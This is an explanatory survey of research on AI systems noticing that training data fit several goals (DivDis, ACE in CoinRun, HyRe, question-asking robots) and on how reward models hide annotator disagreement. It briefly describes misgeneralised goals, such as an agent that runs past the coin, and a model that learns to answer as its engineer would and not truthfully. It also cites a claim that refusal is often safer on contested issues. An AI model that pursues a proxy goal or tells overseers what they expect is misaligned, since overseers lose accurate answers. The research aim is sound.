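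A model taught to ask questions can also learn the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of sums with exactly two unknown numbers, in which the model asked for both before answering. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" Current models ask more sensible questions, but often not the ones they need to. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users, who leave some of their requirements unsaid. On tasks that involve finding information, where most of these omissions occur, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked for clarification in more than 5% of cases (23.0% and 11.8%, respectively). Across the whole benchmark, the models asked 609 questions in total, of which 24% were about something the user had left out and 53% were about something the user had already specified.

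## Can a system notice that its training data fit more than one goal?

In an old machine learning fable, researchers trained a neural network to find tanks hidden in a forest, and it sorted their photos perfectly. But the researchers had photographed the tanks on sunny days and the empty forest on cloudy days, so the network had learned only to distinguish bright pictures from dark ones. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions that contradict each other about the weather and whose tanks they were, and traces the story to a question that Edward Fredkin probably raised at a conference in the 1960s.

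The problem in the fable does occur, though. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) mentions a collection of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a drain in place to treat it. A classifier can learn to detect the drain, and it then does worse on untreated patients.

A person looking at the tank photos might see that they fit two ideas, tanks and sunshine, and ask which one the researchers had in mind. AI safety researchers call it an inductive ambiguity when the same examples support more than one general rule. The CoinRun training levels also had one, since they fit both "fetch the coin" and "run right".

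### Asking about the edges of the wrong idea

Many methods already let a system ask a person to label examples, but the system usually assumes that its basic idea is right and asks about borderline cases. In the tank story, it would probably settle on brightness first, because brightness is simple. It might then generate random grey pixels of middling brightness and ask whether they show a tank. The person doesn't know what the system is testing and correctly answers "no" every time, so the system keeps its wrong idea and makes it more precise, concluding that only very bright pictures show tanks.

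The useful question would have been about a tank under a cloudy sky. To find it, the system needs to represent both ideas and look for a case where the two would lead to different labels. *Ambiguity Detection* instead proposes penalising a classifier for how much of the space of possible inputs it assigns to known categories. That might stop the classifier from labelling the grey pixels, but it would still learn a boundary for only one idea.

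### Two rules for a hospital assistant

In every case the hospital assistant was trained on, the patient and family wanted the same thing, so "do what the patient wants" and "do what the family wants" both fit the data. The table gives invented probabilities that each rule assigns to telling the patient the diagnosis.

| Case | How new does it look? | Patient rule | Family rule | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
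| Training: everyone wants the patient to know | Not at all | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 |
| Training: everyone prefers silence | Not at all | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0 |
| New: the patient asks to know, using an eye-tracking device, and the family agrees | Very | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| New: the notes say "I want to know everything", but the family asks for silence | Hardly at all | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.92 |

A novelty detector would flag the eye-tracking device because it is new, and might miss the family's request. Checking whether the two rules disagree gives the opposite result. The device raises no concern because both rules lead to the same action, but they lead to different actions on the family's request, so it is worth asking about. An assistant with both rules can detect this disagreement without knowing which rule is right.

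### How to make a network learn the second rule

Getting the second rule is the hard part, because networks trained separately all tend to learn the same simple rule. *Diversify and Disambiguate*, or DivDis, instead uses one network with several "heads" that each make their own prediction, and trains them to learn different rules. It needs some unlabelled examples of the new situations as well as the usual labelled training examples.

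Lee, Yao and Finn explain it with photos of cows on grass and camels on sand. A classifier could get all of these right by recognising the animal or by recognising the background. The unlabelled photos include some cows on sand. The method then works as follows:

1. Train every head to label the training photos correctly.
2. At the same time, train the heads to make statistically independent predictions on the unlabelled photos.
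3. Keep each head's overall proportions of "cow" and "camel" close to what the developer expects, so that a head can't just call everything a cow.
4. Rank the unlabelled photos by how far apart the heads' predictions are, and have a person label the top few.
5. Keep the head that gets the most of those right.

The first three steps minimise a single sum:

loss = training errors + λ₁ × (mutual information between heads) + λ₂ × (distance from the expected proportions)

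The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the second and third terms count. Mutual information measures how much one head's answer reveals about another's. Suppose two heads each call half of the unlabelled photos cows. Their mutual information is 1 bit if they agree on every photo, and also if they disagree on every photo, because in both cases one answer reveals the other. It is zero if they agree on exactly half. DivDis trains the heads to be independent rather than to disagree as much as possible, because a head that always reversed the background classifier's answer would still rely on the background.

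Lee and colleagues tested this on photos of birds, using a training set in which every water bird appeared over water and every land bird over land. They scored each method by its lowest accuracy across the four combinations of bird and background. DivDis scored 82.4%, while an ordinary ensemble of two models scored 34.8%. Using labels to choose between the ordinary models raised their score only to 36.0%, so asking for labels helped little unless training had produced two different rules to choose between. DivDis, which had produced two such rules, did better with four labels than two other methods did with 128.

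These test sets were built around a misleading clue. A more natural test used images of possible tumours from a hospital that had supplied none of the labelled data. DivDis was right 90.4% of the time, compared with 86.7% for the best alternative method, a smaller advantage than on the earlier test sets.

### One bit of advice in CoinRun

The researcher Stuart Armstrong calls a related idea concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept to situations where features that used to occur together no longer do. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, he describes an AI that gets its reward from pictures of people. The smiling people have "happy" written across them, and the others have "sad". The face and the word predict the reward equally well until the AI becomes able to change the text. At that point, Armstrong wants it to produce both possible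 meanings of the reward.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied this to the agent that runs past the coin. They first trained an agent in the usual way. Their algorithm, ACE, then collected images from 50 levels with randomly placed coins, where the agent received no reward. It compared these with the training images to produce two possible reward functions, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.

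A person could then look at two pictures, each showing a situation that one of the functions scored highly, and pick the right one. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps with the chosen function as its reward. A "prudent" version got no human answer and maximised the average of the two functions. All the agents played 50,000 new levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
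| Random moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, averaging both goals | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.70% |

More than half the coins lie in the path of any agent that moves right, so the first row is the appropriate baseline. The standard agent beat that baseline by only 3.63 percentage points, probably because it was better at avoiding monsters and holes. After the human choice, ACE beat the baseline by 16.2 points and sometimes turned back for a coin it had passed, but it still missed the coin in 28% of levels.

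The prudent agent's score is encouraging because the agent didn't ask any questions. But averaging worked because an agent can satisfy both goals by fetching the coin and then running to the wall. The hospital assistant can't both tell the patient and stay silent, so it would have to ask.

Armstrong and colleagues say that ACE should be able to solve many other problems of this type, but that is difficult to judge from one game. The algorithm is also proprietary. When Leask, Armstrong and Gorman presented their company's work on ambiguous images in an online post, a reader who asked how it worked was referred to a forthcoming paper. Outsiders therefore can't check the most important step, which is getting from 50 levels of images to exactly the two reward functions that matter.

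### Reward models with a hundred heads

Two of the DivDis researchers later took the idea to reward models. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, gave one reward model 100 heads and trained them all on the same general preference data. Small random differences built into the heads kept them from becoming identical. To adapt the model to a particular user, their method, HyRe, counts each head's mistakes on a few comparisons that the user has labelled:

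weight of a head = exp(−its mistakes) ÷ (sum of exp(−mistakes) over all heads)

If three heads made 0, 1 and 2 mistakes, their weights would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. Unlike DivDis, HyRe keeps all the heads, so one odd answer from the user doesn't eliminate a good head.

The researchers tested this on two sets of comparisons, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. With equal weights, the heads together chose the more helpful answer 66.3% of the time and the less harmful one 50.9% of the time. Reweighting the heads using a few examples about harmlessness raised accuracy on harmlessness to 57.7% but lowered accuracy on helpfulness to 64.2%. So the general preference data were consistent with different priorities, and a few labels could move the model from one to another. The method brought no improvement on four datasets where the researchers suspect the inputs had changed rather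 than people's preferences. It can only choose among rules that some head has already learned.

### Robots that ask about what nobody showed them

Robots often learn a task by watching people do it, and a demonstration can leave out something important. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person teaching a robot to carry coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the laptop doesn't matter or the person was too busy to attend to it.

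Their model of the person shows why more watching wouldn't help. It makes a movement more likely the higher its total of

attention × importance × amount

summed over features such as the distance to the laptop. If the attention to a feature is zero, its importance drops out of the sum, so an importance of 0 and an importance of 10 predict exactly the same demonstrations.

Their system measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations, rather than training rival rules. People tend to keep a feature steady when they are attending to it, so the system compares the variation with that in simulations that did or didn't aim to control the feature. The robot then names the neglected feature, for instance by saying it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations.

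Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. Their new demonstrations slightly improved the robot's learned goal when the robot named the feature (by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1), and slightly worsened it when the robot gave no explanation or just acted out what it had learned so far. But the researchers had told the robot which feature to name, so the study tested the effect of naming the feature, not the robot's ability to find it.

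In a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had the robot show two movements and ask which was better. The robot kept what it had learned about well-taught features and discarded its conclusions about neglected ones. In simulation, its learned goal was 13.0% better after five questions than with a standard method, and 30.8% better in the most favourable case. However, if the robot wrongly classed a well-taught feature as neglected, it discarded good information and had to ask for it again.

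The follow-up also found a weakness in asking about one feature at a time. Some participants liked being told what to focus on, but one wasn't sure how much weight to give that feature against the others. In the simulations, answers that considered only the neglected feature gave no information about how to balance it against the others. Many value questions are about that balance, as when a family weighs honesty against comfort.

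Asking the question in words doesn't guarantee a clear answer either. *Masked IRL* (2025) points out that a robot told only to "stay away" can't tell whether to avoid the laptop, the table or the person.

### Too many rules fit

DivDis and similar methods can separate two rules only if their unlabelled examples include cases where the rules differ. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, found that the proportion of such cases matters too. In their training pictures, a handwritten 0 always appeared with a car and a 1 with a truck. DivDis worked best when the digits and vehicles in the unlabelled pictures were unrelated. D-BAT, a similar method that requires disagreement on every unlabelled example, worked best when the pairing was reversed. Moving away from a method's ideal mix lowered accuracy by up to 30 percentage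 points.

A hospital would therefore have to collect cases in which patients and families want different things before anyone knew to look for them. It wouldn't need to know the right answer in those cases, which is an advantage over the minimax-regret training that Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied. But if such a conflict arises once in 10,000 admissions, a sample of a few hundred admissions will probably contain none.

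The number of possible rules is a deeper problem. A large enough network can fit its training data and still give any answers at all to new questions. For 20 new yes-or-no questions, there are 2²⁰ possible sets of answers, or just over a million. Spreading the heads widely over these possibilities doesn't ensure that any of them is close to the truth. Suppose there are four new cases and the right answer is "yes" in all of them. Seven rules might answer as follows:

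YNYN, YYNN, YNNY, NYNY, NNYY, NYYN, NNNN

No two of these rules agree on more than two cases, so they are very diverse. But none gets more than two answers right, which is no better than tossing a coin. Benoit and colleagues prove that a similar set can exist for larger numbers of cases.

In practice, DivDis does better than this because networks learn some rules more readily than others, and the rule people want is often among them. Its success therefore depends on the choice of network. On the bird photos and on a collection of household objects, using the second-best network instead of the best lowered performance by 10 to 20 points. Benoit and colleagues tried to recover the loss by adding more heads, but going from two to five brought no meaningful improvement.

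Many of the rules that fit also differ only in trivial ways. Armstrong gives the example of pictures of two zeros or two ones, stacked vertically. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a classifier could rely on the left curve of the upper zero, the right curve, or any of hundreds of other fragments. He suggests that unlabelled data can show which differences matter, because pictures with a zero above a one separate top from bottom but leave each digit whole. Merker and colleagues instead used a language model to remove irrelevant features, so that the robot wouldn't ask about its distance from an apple or a fork. That is easy when everyone agrees that the fork doesn't matter, but when people disagree about which features of a choice are morally relevant, the filter could remove the feature they are arguing about.

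### What the examples meant and what people value

Suppose the hospital assistant finds the case where its two rules conflict and asks its developer which one the examples were supposed to teach. The developer says, "Follow the patient." That settles which rule the developer intended, but the patients in the Jeddah survey would still disagree about obeying the family. The developer has taken one side of that dispute, perhaps without knowing it exists. In CoinRun, one answer was enough because the designers had wanted the agent to get the coin and nobody disagreed.

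The heads can also agree on a contested question. If the training data include a thousand conflicts between patients and families, and developers gave each one the majority's answer, "tell the patient", every head has to reproduce those labels, so the heads will probably agree on the next conflict too. The assistant then asks nothing, although the question is as contested as before. Comparing rival rules shows what the examples left open, and the examples may leave nothing open in a long-running dispute if developers have labelled enough cases of it.

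Sometimes there is no earlier intention to recover. Armstrong points out that the everyday idea of temperature split into two, the quantity that physicists measure and the feeling of being hot or cold. Nobody who used the old word had chosen between them. He also describes extending "all men are created equal" to votes for women as a good extension of a moral idea, even though it went far beyond what the writers intended. He doesn't believe that human values have a "true essence" to discover. If he is right, a designer asked what "good for the patient" means in an unforeseen situation may have to decide, and shouldn't present that decision as what the examples meant all along.

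Asking a person can also fail when one of the rival rules is to give the answers that person would give. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers a system that could learn either to answer correctly or to answer as its human engineer would. Both rules are optimal in training if all the engineer's labels are correct. They differ only where the engineer is wrong, and there the engineer's answer would favour the wrong rule. The question about the tank works because a person can see whether the picture contains a tank.

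Asking several people about the same case could show what sort of ambiguity a system has found. If everyone who knows what the hospital intended picks the patient rule, the examples were probably just unclear. If informed people keep picking different rules, as HyRe's weights shifted between helpfulness and harmlessness, the question is probably contested. This test requires keeping each person's answers separate.

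## How does preference data hide the questions on which people disagree?

If half the doctors in a hospital would follow the patient's wishes and half would follow the family's, a record of each doctor's answers would show the split. But developers usually pool comparisons from many anonymous annotators. The reward model learns which of two answers won, but not who chose it or why, and it has to give each answer a single score. Strong disagreement among annotators can therefore produce the same scores as a few careless choices.

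### From votes to scores

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It turns the scores of two answers, *u*(A) and *u*(B), into the probability that an annotator prefers A:

*P*(A beats B) = exp(*u*(A)) ÷ (exp(*u*(A)) + exp(*u*(B)))

Only the gap between the scores matters. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and the probability rises towards 100% as A's lead grows. Training works backwards, from the votes to the scores. If A gets 80% of the votes and B gets 20%, the gap that fits best is:

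*u*(B) − *u*(A) = ln(0.2 ÷ 0.8) ≈ −1.39

The formula treats a split vote as noise around scores that everyone shares. This is right when everyone mildly prefers A and picks B by mistake a fifth of the time. But the same 80 to 20 split can occur when most people slightly prefer A and a fifth care intensely about getting B. The formula gives a gap of −1.39 in both cases.

That gap preserves the size of the split, unless the developers kept only the majority label. But a system that maximises its score will pick A whether A leads by 1.39 or by 10.

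### The students who needed the grant

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's judgment but isn't given to the reward model. Its example is a company whose chatbot helps students apply to college. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and would rather see something else, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. This is slightly better for most users but much worse for students who need the grant to afford college.

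Some invented numbers show how far the scores can be from the average benefit. Suppose that mentioning the grant costs 80% of users 1 point each, because it wastes their time, and is worth 20 points to the other 20%. The average benefit is:

0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = +3.2

Mentioning the grant is clearly better on average. But it gets only 20% of the votes, so its learned score is 1.39 below the score for leaving it out.

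If users rated the options in points instead of comparing them, a model trained to predict the ratings would learn the average of +3.2. But one person's 20 may not mean the same as another's, and anyone who wants more influence can exaggerate their ratings. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that serving whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

A user's income is only one kind of hidden context. An annotator's choice may also depend on the day of the week, on whether she was asked to judge helpfulness or harmlessness, or on a momentary slip. The reward model has to combine choices made under all these conditions into one ranking.

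### A voting rule nobody chose

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training combines annotators' preferences by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average share of the vote against each of the others. Suppose annotators compare three ways a doctor could handle a serious diagnosis. Sixty per cent rank telling the patient outright first, asking her how much she wants to know second, and telling only the family last. The other 40% rank asking her first, telling only the family second, and telling her outright last.

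| Option | Votes against "tell her" | Votes against "ask her" | Votes against "tell the family" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell her outright | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Ask her first | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Tell only the family | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers telling the patient outright to either alternative, but asking her first is chosen more often on average across the comparisons, so it gets the highest score. The Bradley-Terry scores that best fit this table predict that about 58% of people would choose asking over telling, but only 40% do.

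Asking first may well be a good compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But the developers didn't choose this rule and may not know they are using it. Its result also depends on which options people happen to compare. If the developers dropped "tell only the family", telling the patient outright would win 60 to 40.

Borda count also rewards people for misreporting their preferences. If the 60% falsely said they preferred telling the family over asking the patient, asking the patient would fall to an average of 40% and telling her outright would come first.

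The theorem assumes unlimited votes, every pair compared equally often, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. None of these assumptions holds exactly in practice, so a real reward model only approximates Borda count and may rank options in a way that matches no named voting rule.

### More votes of the same kind don't help

Suppose the low-income students in the example gained only 2 points from hearing about the grant. The average benefit would then be −0.8 + 0.4 = −0.4, so it would be better not to mention the grant. But everyone would vote the same way as when the average was +3.2, so no method that uses only these votes can get both cases right, however many people vote. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) similarly finds that the ranking by average reward can't be learned without information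 about the annotators.

One possible solution is to ask each person the same question several times. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, assume that each person follows the Bradley-Terry formula with her own scores. Under this assumption, someone who picks A over B 95% of the time cares more about the difference than someone who picks A 60% of the time. They prove that the number of repeats needed per person grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average value between two options, so halving Δ adds only a fixed number of repeats.

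Existing data rarely contain those repeats. By January 2024, LM Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models, had collected 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

A bigger worry is that consistency may not measure how much people care. Offered a choice between a ten-pound note and another with a penny taped to it, you would take the one with the penny every time, though you would gain only a penny. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) instead estimates the average reward from how long anonymous annotators take to choose. This avoids asking anyone twice, but it may have the same problem, since you would probably choose between the two notes quickly too.

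### Learning a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore aim first to detect hidden context, not to recover the average. Their method, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. In the simpler version, the range is a bell curve with a mean μ and a spread σ (its standard deviation). The model assumes that each comparison draws one score from each answer's curve and that the higher score wins:

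*P*(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) ÷ √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. Training adjusts the means and spreads until these probabilities fit the votes as well as possible. A second version drops the bell curve and learns a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores.

A model can learn the spread of an answer's scores because answers with a wide spread win and lose comparisons in an unusual pattern. For example, a refusal to help with a dangerous request loses to almost everything when annotators look for helpfulness and beats almost everything when they look for harmlessness. If a single middling score described the refusal, it would reliably beat bad answers and reliably lose to good ones. Because it does neither, a wide spread fits its record better.

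The first test used made-up options numbered from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 were worth their own number. The rest were worth either twice their number or nothing, depending on a coin toss the model couldn't observe. Option 0.9 was therefore worth more on average than option 0.7, but it would win only about half of its comparisons, while option 0.7 would win about 80%. Borda count therefore ranks option 0.7 higher. The scores from ordinary training closely followed Borda count. The new method correctly gave wide spreads to the options affected by the coin toss.

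The next test used a collection of judgments from Anthropic. Annotators had judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness, and the researchers didn't tell the model which was which. They measured the effect of hidden context by the explained variance:

*r*² = variance of the means ÷ (variance of the means + average of σ²)

A value of 1 would mean that the answers themselves explain all the variation in the scores, and lower values suggest more hidden context.

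| Training data | *r*², bell curves | *r*², evenly spaced scores |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Mixing the two kinds of judgment lowered the explained variance in both versions, as it should if the method detects hidden context. But 0.53 is the result for mixed data in one version and for harmlessness alone in the other, so a developer who had only the mixed data and got 0.53 couldn't tell whether it was low.

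The learned mean isn't the missing average either. If only 20% of users vote for mentioning the grant, the formula gives that option the lower mean, whatever the spreads are.

### What caution gained and cost

A developer could use the spread by judging each answer by the low end of its range of scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues used the 1st percentile, the value that only 1% of an answer's possible scores fall below. This penalises answers that do well by one standard and badly by another.

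They tested the reward model on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. For each jailbreak, the model scored one safe answer and one harmful one. They also measured how often it agreed with annotators about which of two answers to a harmless prompt was more helpful.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Picked the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
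| One score, helpfulness data | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| One score, harmlessness data | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| One score, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curves, both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curves, both, 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Evenly spaced scores, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Evenly spaced scores, both, 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The best cautious model preferred the harmful answer about half as often as the ordinary one trained on both kinds of data, but it was two percentage points less accurate about helpfulness. The improvement came entirely from the caution. Without it, both new versions did worse on jailbreaks than the ordinary model. The researchers didn't train a chatbot with any of these reward models, so the table shows only how the models scored existing answers.

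Caution worked here because people mostly agree that a chatbot shouldn't help with the harmful requests. It is less clear how caution would handle a real conflict of interests. Suppose leaving out the Pell Grant is worth 0 to everyone, and mentioning it is worth −1 to most users and +20 to the rest. A cautious system leaves it out to avoid the −1. But we could just as well set the value of mentioning it to 0 for everyone. Leaving it out is then worth +1 to most users and −20 to the rest, so a cautious system mentions it. Each user gains or loses the same amount under either description, and would vote the same way. The cautious choice therefore depends on where we arbitrarily set each person's zero.

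### What the votes leave open about the spread

Someone who wants a system to stop at contested choices might tell it to ask a person whenever the spread is above some limit, such as 2. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, show why comparisons alone can't justify such a limit. In the bell-curve version, two changes leave every predicted vote exactly the same:

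- adding the same number to every mean
- multiplying every mean and every spread by the same positive number

If we multiply everything by 10, a spread of 0.5 becomes 5 and crosses the limit, though no prediction has changed.

Both changes preserve the order of the means and the ratio between any two spreads, so it still makes sense to say that one answer has twice the spread of another. They also preserve the gap between two means, measured in units of spread. The explained variance stays the same because the multiplication affects the top and bottom of the fraction equally.

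However, the votes may not determine even these. If annotators compare only two answers to a prompt and split 80/20, the votes establish only that the gap between the means is about 0.84 times √(σ_A² + σ_B²). The spread could belong mostly to A, mostly to B or equally to both. Finding out requires comparisons with other answers, or a network that applies what it has learned from similar prompts.

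The problem gets worse when a system has to compare different prompts. Annotators compare two answers to the *same* prompt, so we could multiply the means and spreads by 10 for one prompt, leave them unchanged for another, and still predict every vote correctly. A network that uses the same weights for all prompts won't set each prompt's scale completely independently, but the votes don't rule out doing so. The votes alone therefore don't establish that answers about a dying patient have a wider spread than answers about a kettle, and detecting contested questions requires that comparison.

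Fang and colleagues solve this with two anchors, fixed levels of quality that raters apply to one answer at a time. Suppose we place "acceptable" at 0 and "good" at 2. If *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the points on a standard bell curve that correspond to the shares of raters who put the answer above each level, then:

σ = (2 − 0) ÷ (*z*₁ − *z*₂) and μ = 0 + σ × *z*₁

If 84% call an answer at least acceptable and 16% call it good, *z*₁ is 1 and *z*₂ is −1, so the spread is 1 and the mean is 1. If the shares are 69% and 31%, *z*₁ is 0.5 and *z*₂ is −0.5, so the mean is still 1 but the spread is 2. Raters disagree more about the second answer, and we can measure how much more even if the answers belong to different prompts. One anchor wouldn't be enough, because it gives one equation for two unknowns, the mean and the spread.

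This assumes that the bell curve is the right shape and that raters mean the same thing by "good". If some raters are stricter than others, their strictness will look like disagreement about the answer.

In experiments with a small language model trained on MultiPref, a collection of human comparisons, learning a spread without anchors hardly helped, giving 73.2% accuracy on a standard test compared with 71.7% for ordinary Bradley-Terry training. Anchors raised accuracy to between 78.4% and 82.1%, but the anchor labels came from other AI models. Fang and colleagues turned a single AI score for each answer into its two labels, so the labels contained no disagreement between human raters. The higher accuracy may come largely from the extra information about quality, so it doesn't show that the learned spread measures how much people disagree.

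### Finding real disagreements

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked at what annotators disagree about. They recovered the individual votes behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, another collection of human judgments of AI answers, and found diverging preferences in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They then sorted samples of these pairs by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair.

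| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Vague prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Whether to refuse | 5% | 4% |
| How to refuse | 20% | 0% |

Most of these disagreements weren't mistakes, so it is wrong to treat them all as noise. But few resemble the dispute about the dying patient. A system that stopped to ask people whenever annotators tend to disagree would mostly ask about style preferences, such as whether they like bullet points.

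Ordinary reward models couldn't find even these disagreements. In theory, a model trained on every individual vote should give the two answers in a divisive pair similar scores. Zhang and colleagues found that small score gaps identified divisive pairs slightly worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.44 on MultiPref and 0.49 on HelpSteer2, where 0.5 is chance. One difficulty is that a small gap can also mean that everyone considers the two answers equally good.

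Models that learn a spread did somewhat better but were still far from reliable. The bell-curve method of Siththaranjan and colleagues scored 0.55 and 0.57, but it picked the preferred answer in only 53% of MultiPref pairs, compared with 65% for ordinary training on the same votes. Zhang and colleagues improved on it by also using ties and distinguishing slight preferences from strong ones. Their version scored 0.62 and 0.58 and was as accurate as ordinary training. A model that predicted the full range of ratings, from 1 to 5, scored 0.65 on HelpSteer2.

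Language models that developers use as judges can also hide disagreement in a similar way. The judge that Zhang and colleagues tested named a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs that divided people and in 73% of those on which people agreed. In another set of tests, they found six vague prompts that had led at least one system to ask the user for clarification. The judge marked down the request for clarification in five of the six cases. The sample is tiny, but a developer who relied on such a judge would be training systems not to ask for clarification.

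### One hump or two

A bell curve has a single peak, so it can't represent two camps. For the Pell Grant, it would put the most likely value somewhere between −1 and 20, where there are no users. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by borrowing a technique from image generators. Its model starts from random noise and refines it into a score. Repeating this 32 times gives a set of scores that can form any number of clusters.

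They compared the results with repeated human ratings from HelpSteer2, which run from 0 to 4. When an answer's helpfulness ratings were within one point of each other, the model's scores had several peaks in 37.6% of cases. This rose to 55.5% when the ratings were at least two points apart, and to 63.2% when an answer received both low and high ratings. The pattern for correctness was almost the same.

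So the model picks up some of the disagreement, but several peaks are only weak evidence that people disagree about a particular answer. Ratings were at least two points apart for about 43% of all answers, and the figures imply that this share rises only to about 53% among answers with several peaks. This version of the model also learned from ratings. A second version learned from comparisons alone, but Wang and colleagues did not test it against human disagreement.

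Scoring answers cautiously, by subtracting 0.4 times the spread from each answer's mean, raised the model's accuracy at choosing the best of 32 answers only slightly, from 57.6% to 57.8%.

A group of reward models can also represent several camps. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train models in sequence, each to correct the remaining errors of the earlier ones, and give each a weight. They aim to match the weights to the votes, so that if 80% of people prefer A, the models that prefer A have 80% of the weight. On four datasets, groups of two to four models matched the votes better than any single model that always sides with the majority could. This is a weak baseline, because a single reward model can also predict an 80/20 split, with a Bradley-Terry gap of 1.39. The advantage of a group is that each model has a consistent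 point of view, so a developer can use each one to train a separate version of the chatbot.

These points of view needn't belong to real people, though. Suppose annotators split 50–50 on telling a patient her diagnosis and 50–50 on telling her how long she has to live. The same annotators may favour openness both times, or their answers to the two questions may be unrelated. The pooled votes are the same in both cases. Halpern and colleagues accept that infinitely many mixtures of people fit the same votes, and look for any one of them. They also say that matching the votes may be the wrong aim for highly contested issues, where a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer.

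### Asking annotators something else

Developers would have to collect the missing information, since it isn't in the votes. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) work out what two simple changes would reveal: asking the same person twice, and letting people answer "neither". The table applies their results to three situations that all produce an 80/20 split when people have to choose.

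| What people think | Two different people disagree | One person gives two different answers | "Neither", if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers A but errs a fifth of the time | 32% | 32% | 0% |
| 80% always prefer A and 20% always prefer B | 32% | 0% | 0% |
| 60% always prefer A and 40% have no preference and guess | 32% | 20% | 40% |

The first column of figures is the same in all three situations, so comparing different people's answers doesn't help tell them apart. The difference between that column and the next measures lasting disagreement between people. It is 0 points in the first situation, 32 in the second and 12 in the third.

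A developer can average out the errors in the first situation and offer each group what it prefers in the second. In the third, Saravanan and colleagues suggest asking more questions or declining to choose. They tested their method only on simulated data, and asking someone twice won't reveal a careless mistake they make both times.

People can be inconsistent about which answer they prefer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten people judged the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart. They preferred the same answer both times in only 68% of 75 comparisons. When people change their minds this often, a single vote from each person is poor evidence of a lasting dispute.

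Developers could also ask whether each answer is acceptable instead of which one is better. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this with 20 Malaysian participants in *Hidden Consensus*. For each of 107 prompts on local topics, three people judged three AI-written answers separately. On 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two of the three judges accepted more than one answer. Choosing a single winner would have discarded the other acceptable answers. The researchers illustrate the problem with a question about when Malaysia became independent, to which both 1957 and 1963 are reasonable answers. The Federation of Malaya gained independence in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963.

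The 79% is close to what chance would produce. The judges accepted 625 of the 963 answers they rated, or 65%. If each had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of the prompts would still have had more than one answer with majority support. Three judges per prompt are also too few to show that any particular runner-up had broad support. The study's evidence about individual judges is firmer: they accepted more than one answer 70% of the time when they had the chance.

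A forced choice can also make people seem more divided than they are. If everyone accepts both answers and 80% slightly prefer A, the votes split 80/20. The votes may split the same way if 20% of people find A unacceptable. Asking people whether each answer is acceptable would distinguish the two cases, and only the second gives a system much reason to stop.

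## Can uncertainty be sorted into missing data and human disagreement?

A reward model's prediction of which of two answers people prefer may be uncertain because its training data contain few similar comparisons. This is epistemic uncertainty, which more training data would remove. The prediction may also be uncertain because annotators made many similar comparisons and disagreed about which answer was better. Variation in the labels, such as this disagreement, causes aleatoric uncertainty, which remains however much data of the same kind developers collect.

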